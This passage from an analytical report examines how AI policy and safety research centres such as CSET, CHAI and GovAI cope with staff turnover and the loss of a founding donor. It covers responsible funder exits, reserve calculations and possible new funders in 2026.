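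This understates the value of security to anyone who can't afford six months without pay, or whose visa depends on the job. It also leaves out why people choose a center. Some academics have turned down jobs at AI companies, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Someone who accepted lower pay to do independent work might still leave if the job is about to end. Longer funding is most likely to keep people like this, along with operations staff and others whom AI companies are not trying to hire.

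Money doesn't always keep people at AI companies either. By August 2026, four co-founders of Thinking Machines, a well-funded AI startup, had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). One of them said the role was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Tech Brew (2026) linked a series of departures from AI companies in February 2026 to the difficulty of balancing safety against the need for revenue. Centers could hire some of the people who leave for that reason, and a center with several years of funding could make them a much better offer than one with a few months left.

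### When a departure is a success

A policy center may want many of its staff to leave. In an older notice, CSET encouraged its research fellows, who were generally less than ten years out of graduate school, to enter public service after their fellowships. CSET's founding grant was partly meant to prepare people for such jobs, so the center would be failing at part of its purpose if everybody stayed for ten years.

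A center's total staff count doesn't show how many people left and how many were hired. CSET's net loss of about 13 full-time employees after 2023 could mean 13 departures and no hires, or 30 departures and 17 hires. There appears to be no published turnover rate for CSET, CHAI or similar centers.

Knowing where people went would help, but it could still mislead:

| Departure | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
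| A fellow finishes a two-year term and joins a government department | Intended |
| A fellow joins the same department a year early because the center's grant may not be renewed | Harmful to the center, though it looks like a success |
| A researcher joins an AI company's safety team | A loss for the center and for public research, but perhaps a gain for safety |
| An operations manager leaves because the grant is ending, and the job stays empty | Harmful |

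The move to a company is the hardest to judge. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after leaving academia, AI researchers were publishing about 64 percent fewer papers than similar people who had moved between universities. A safety researcher might still prevent more harm inside a company than by publishing at CHAI, but outsiders would find it harder to learn from the work or check it.

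To separate intended from harmful turnover, a center would have to record each person's scheduled contract end date, departure date, reason for leaving and new employer, along with whether it offered an extension and how long it took to fill the job. CSET's online alumni page could provide some of the new employers, but only the center knows who left early or would have stayed with a longer contract.

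The dates would be especially useful if several centers shared them. If departures rise in the last year of a grant and fall after a renewal, uncertainty about funding is probably causing people to leave, and longer commitments should help. If people leave at the same rate whether their center has four years of funding left or four months, the cause is more likely to be pay, computing power or the center itself.

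## How can a center and its funder prepare for the end of a grant?

A funder can make its exit easier on a center by giving early notice, paying a tie-off grant, explaining publicly why it is leaving and introducing other donors. The center can build a reserve, stagger the end dates of its grants and decide in advance what it would cut. Most of these steps work much better when taken a year or more before the grant ends.

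### An orderly exit

Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, set out seven elements of a responsible exit. All three work on evaluation and learning at American foundations, and they drew on earlier research, focus groups, interviews and their own experience. They restated the elements in April 2026 in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?*, on the Center for Effective Philanthropy's blog:

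1. Enter responsibly, by telling grantees at the start why the funder has come and when it might leave.
2. Make an exit plan with a timeline, and keep it flexible.
3. Communicate clearly and often, and listen to the replies.
4. Build fair relationships with grantees long before the exit.
5. Help grantees to last, by strengthening them throughout and reducing grants over at least a year.
6. Prepare the funder's own staff to manage the exit.
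7. Record what happened and share the lessons.

No one appears to have tested whether grantees do better when a funder follows this advice. Vazquez told Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, that funders rarely go back to measure the longer-term effects of an exit. He added that even a good exit does harm, because money is leaving.

Some foundations apply the first element strictly. The California Health Care Foundation tells some grantees at the start that it is a seed funder, which in practice means five to ten years of support. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* reported that the Kataly Foundation, which is spending down its assets, tells grantees that their first grant will be the largest and may be the only one. Open Philanthropy applied the element only partly with CSET, when it warned that it would reconsider its support if Jason Matheny left.

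#### Notice

Funders and grantees remember exits very differently. Behrens and Gordillo (2019), in *Foundation Exits*, surveyed both groups.

| | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Most common length of notice | Two to three years | One year or less |
| Funder helped to strengthen the organization | 64% | 6% |
| Funder had a well-developed exit plan | 100% | Nearly 40% |
| Grantees helped to make the plan | Nearly 90% of funders with a formal plan | None |

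Only 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed the survey, about 11 percent of those invited, and the nonprofits were not necessarily grantees of those foundations. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the two groups were describing different exits, rather than remembering the same exits differently. But the foundations took an average of four years between deciding to leave and making their last grant, so many could have given long notice.

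One nonprofit got less than three months' notice after eight or nine years of steady support. Its representative thought losing the grant had probably cost more than the grant was worth, since the organization had to change its staffing and programs and raise emergency money.

Notice can also come too early. Bell and colleagues warned that early notice may cause unnecessary stress, and at a research center it may prompt the best-qualified people to leave first. Two years' notice is a reasonable compromise for most centers. It is long enough to complete one- and two-year contracts already signed, but not for a new doctoral student to finish.

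#### The last grants

The Skillman Foundation in Detroit withdrew from one of its fields over three years, reducing its grants each year. It gave more to the organizations that the exit would hurt most, and added separate money for planning or fundraising. Nonprofits often spend everything they get on their programs, so the separate money made it easier to prepare for the end of the foundation's grants.

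The MacArthur Foundation could take three or four years to close a long-running program, and it sometimes spent more in those years than before. Program officers used the time to introduce grantees to new funders. The foundation also made some final "capstone" investments to prepare grantees for the future.

General support is the most useful kind of tie-off grant, because the center can use it for salaries or the costs of closing. Several funders told Behrens and Gordillo that it is also the hardest kind to replace. A center that uses its last general grant to hire more people will have a larger gap to fill when the grant ends.

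#### A public reason and other donors

A center's next donor will want to know why the last one left. MacArthur told its grantees that it was concentrating on fewer issues and was not judging their work. The NoVo Foundation, a funder of work for women and girls, was less clear in 2020. It seemed to blame a fall in the value of its shares but also announced a "move into our next chapter", and grantees reacted angrily.

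A funder's silence can also discourage other donors. Outsiders can't tell whether Open Philanthropy has stopped funding CSET, so a potential donor might assume either that CSET still has plenty of money or that its main supporter has lost confidence in it. A short public statement would settle the question with little effort.

Introductions to other donors help less reliably. Five foundations in Behrens and Gordillo's survey had helped grantees look for new money, mostly by introducing or recommending other foundations. Two of the four foundations interviewed had also done this, and both said it was difficult and did not always work.

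The magazine Pacific Standard got almost none of this help. One publisher and its owner supplied most of the magazine's $3.5 million budget, and its editor said they had repeatedly assured him of a long-term commitment. On August 7, 2019, he announced that they were shutting the magazine down, and it closed nine days later.

### Open Society's exits in 2021

The Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network of the investor George Soros, spent heavily on ending its support well and still drew many complaints. In 2021 it was running about 40 programs and foundations. It decided to focus on fewer priorities and planned to end or sharply reduce its global work on public health, education and several other subjects.

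Kulish's New York Times report, *George Soros is making changes at his foundation while he still can*, put the money set aside for tie-off grants at $400 million and described them as "a final year or so of funding". Inside Philanthropy's *Inside OSF's Radical Restructuring* reported $200 million in recommended grants, most of them for 12 to 18 months. The recommendations may have covered only part of the money set aside, but neither report explains the difference. Most of the grants were general support.

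Many of the complaints were about communication and speed. US grantees got a mass email that began with good news and put the warning further down, and they learned what it meant only from phone calls over the following days. Public health groups were shocked to lose a funder during a pandemic. Staff said leaders had hardly consulted the people who worked with grantees. Their union had heard that employees at all levels asked for more time to leave responsibly and that managers refused.

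More than 150 Open Society employees took buyouts, so some grantees probably lost the people who knew their work best. Devex's *OSF's new strategy bets on longer-term, more flexible funding* reported that Open Society had cut its staff from about 2,000 to 500 by the end of the restructuring.

The tie-off grants helped. The Legal Action Center, which works on criminal justice and drug policy, had been getting $350,000 a year from Open Society, about 5 percent of its budget. Its president, Paul Samuels, said the money would be hard to replace, but that the notice and the last grant had made the loss much easier to manage. He also hoped that another part of Open Society would fund the center again. This was realistic, since Kulish reported that some grantees would get new support, but it left the center unsure whether to plan for a permanent loss.

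MacKenzie Scott gave the Legal Action Center $8 million the next year, a stroke of luck that other grantees could not count on. Samuels was the only nonprofit leader the Times had quoted by name, and *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* suggested that this may have brought his group to Scott's attention.

### How long would a reserve last?

Twelve to 18 months of support is generous for an organization losing 5 percent of its income, but a center losing its main donor has a much larger share of its income to replace.

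Suppose a center spends $6 million a year. One donor gives $5.1 million (85 percent) of that, other sources give the remaining $900,000, and the center has $2 million in reserve. If the donor stops giving all at once, the center is short by $425,000 a month, and its reserve lasts 4.7 months.

If the donor instead pays half its usual amount in the first year and a quarter in the second, in equal monthly payments, the shortfall in the first year is $212,500 a month. The reserve then lasts 9.4 months, so it runs out before the second year of the tie-off grant begins.

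If the center also cuts its spending by a fifth at the start, the monthly shortfall falls to $112,500 and it has $650,000 left after the first year. The shortfall then rises to about $219,000 a month, so the money lasts about 15 months in all.

| What the donor does | What the center does | How long the reserve lasts after full payments end |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Keeps spending | 4.7 months |
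| Stops at once | Cuts spending by a fifth at the end | 6.2 months |
| Gives a year's notice, then stops | Cuts by a fifth when it gets the notice | 9.8 months |
| Pays half, then a quarter | Keeps spending | 9.4 months |
| Pays half, then a quarter | Cuts by a fifth at the start | 15 months |
| Pays the same tie-off money in one sum at the start | Cuts by a fifth at the start | 17.9 months |
| Gives a year's notice, then pays half and a quarter | Cuts by a fifth when it gets the notice | 20.5 months |

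A donor that announces its exit a year before the current grant ends pays nothing extra, and the center can save $1.2 million in that year. The tie-off grant costs about $3.8 million, but its value depends on when the money arrives. In the 15-month case, the center runs out of money while nearly $1 million of the grant is still unpaid. Paying the whole grant at the start would keep the center running almost three months longer and cost the donor only a little lost interest.

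These figures are slightly optimistic. Layoffs take time, and if the cuts took effect three months late, the 15 months would fall to 13.6. A center also needs money to close, and if it held back $500,000 for final pay and closing costs, the 4.7 months would fall to 3.5.

Even after the cut, the center would need $3.9 million a year from somebody else to stay open. A tie-off grant only gives it more time to find that money.

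### What a center can do before the last year

A center can arrange for its grants to end in different years. If the center in the example had three donors who each gave $2 million a year, losing one would leave a gap of $2 million, which its reserve would cover for a year. Staggering grants takes more of the director's time. If three-year grants end one at a time, the director must negotiate a renewal every year and report to three funders. A center with a single donor can still ask for two grants with different end dates, so that one refusal does not stop all its money at once.

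A center can also ask about renewal early. A director with a five-year grant who asks at the start of year four has a year to get an answer and, if the answer is no, another year to act on it. But the funder will have only three years of work to judge, and the center probably spent much of the first year hiring.

A reserve takes money from current research. To cover a full year without its main donor, the center in the example would need $5.1 million. If it saved $300,000 a year, or 5 percent of its budget, it would take more than ten years to build its reserve from $2 million to that amount, and it would employ about one fewer person during that time. Its donors would also have to let it save. A founding donor could do this at little cost by including a reserve in the first grant.

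#### Several kinds of income

CSET has added memberships and company gifts to its foundation grants. RAND, a much older and larger American policy research organization, has diversified its funding much further. Its *How We're Funded* lists more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Coefficient Giving recommended one of the unrestricted gifts to RAND.

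| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | $334.2 million | 71% |
| Contributions | $59.2 million | 13% |
| Foundations | $32.2 million | 7% |
| Other sources | $44.1 million | 9% |

RAND's largest funding line, from national security agencies, is only about 17 percent of the total, so RAND could survive the loss of any one client. It would still suffer badly if the federal government cut research spending across all agencies. Clients sponsor most of its research, and it relies on philanthropy for questions too big, complex or new for them. A center that followed RAND's example would gain security but lose some of the freedom of a founding grant. It would also need staff to win and manage contracts.

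#### Posts on the university's budget

A host university can take over some of a center's posts, a protection CHAI's professors already have. But the university has to find the salary every year. It will probably expect teaching in return, and it will prefer people who fit an existing department. Engineers, policy analysts and operations staff are much less likely to get such posts.

A donor can make a post more likely to outlast the grant by paying for its first few years if the university promises to pay afterward. They have to agree on this while the donor still has money to offer, because a university has little reason to take on new costs once the donor has left.

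### Leaving the university, merging or closing

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent nonprofit in 2021, according to GovAI. It became independent partly because of Oxford's restrictions and partly because its founder, Allan Dafoe, could take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his university post.

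To become independent, GovAI had to set up a board, raise money and find a temporary legal home. It used a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes legal responsibility for a project until the project becomes a charity itself. According to GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*, the sponsor's trustees had authority over GovAI during this period, so leaving the university did not make it fully independent right away.

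GovAI did not become independent of its main donor either. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and it did not accept donations from for-profit organizations. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, worth about $13 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million, granted only a month after another grant. GovAI had received at least eight grants in two and a half years, whereas CSET's founding grant covered five years.

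The move has worked well so far. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* says that its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in a year and that a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. But GovAI left a difficult host while its main donor was still willing to pay. A center that leaves its host while losing its donor would have to take on payroll, insurance and audits just as its income fell.

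That center might do better to merge with a larger organization, which could spread those costs over more people. The center would probably lose its name, its director's position and some control over what it studies. A university center also can't merge simply by signing an agreement; its staff would have to take new jobs with the other organization, and the funder would have to agree to move any unspent grant money.

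The remaining option is for a center to close on purpose. The Full Frame Initiative, an American charity that advised nonprofits and government agencies on well-being, closed in June 2025 with $1.6 million in the bank and strong demand for its work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* (2025) reported that the charity considered a planned closing the best way to carry its mission forward. A charity that closes while it still has money can pay its staff properly, finish its projects and hand its work to others, but it gives up the chance of being rescued.

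A center has to make this decision sooner than its directors may expect. Suppose the center in the example wanted six months to close, with spending falling steadily to zero. Closing would cost $1.5 million, or a little over $1 million after subtracting other income. If the donor stopped giving immediately, the center would have about two months to look for a replacement before it had to start closing.

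### Who could replace a founding donor in late 2026?

More money is available for work on AI than when CSET and CHAI opened, but the largest figures are estimates of what donors own or might give, and a center can hire people only with money that someone has promised it.

TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for global health. If Coefficient Giving's staff have just turned a center down, the organization's donors other than Good Ventures are a poor alternative source of funding.

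The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is by far the wealthiest of the new funders. At the end of 2025, its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion ($140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news article, reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and had paid several hundred million dollars.

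Much of that money is for other purposes. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 community nonprofits sharing $50 million.

AI Resilience is the program closest to the work of an AI center. Its head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas for the program: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. OpenAI said the money for model safety would support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. These purposes suit CHAI better than CSET. Zaremba also expected the foundation to put $25 billion into resilience and disease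 research "in the years ahead", but gave no dates.

A center that got most of its budget from this foundation would have a serious conflict of interest whenever it wrote about OpenAI. The foundation is legally a nonprofit, but its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

Anthropic's founders and employees are a potentially larger source of funding, but a less proven one so far. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that they and the OpenAI Foundation together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10 percent of that would come to $37 billion a year. TNW noted that this depends on both companies completing their planned stock-market listings. There appears to be no public total of what Anthropic's founders and staff have already given to AI centers.

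AI companies also give money. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, but neither commitment is likely to pay for a center's core budget. OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Giving through such a fund puts some distance between the company and the researchers it supports.

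Governments pay for a lot of research at RAND, but their AI agencies have small budgets. LawAI (2026) put the yearly budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at roughly $10 million, which is less than CSET's average yearly income from Open Philanthropy, so even the agency's whole budget could not replace the founding donor. A center would have a better chance of getting funding from defense and security departments, if it were willing to do the research they wanted.

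Some new funders have narrower aims. Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for grants in September, but only for community-led projects in education, work and the arts, so few research centers would qualify.

| Possible source | Paid or committed | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's other donors | A little over $200 million in 2025, for all causes | More donors after the AI companies' listings |
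| OpenAI Foundation | $41 million in 2025; $1 billion approved in eight months of 2026, of which several hundred million paid | $25 billion for resilience and disease research, with no dates |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | No public total | Part of an estimated $37 billion a year, shared with the OpenAI Foundation |
| AI companies | $7.5 million from OpenAI for alignment research; $350 million from Anthropic for other work | No public total |
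| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yearly budget of about $10 million, for all its own work | No known plan to fund outside centers |

The center in the example needs $3.9 million a year, only 3 percent of the resilience grants that Zaremba described. Timing may be a harder problem than the amount. The OpenAI Foundation had paid out only part of the $1 billion it approved over eight months, so a center whose reserve lasts 4.7 months could win a grant and still have to lay people off before the first payment arrived.
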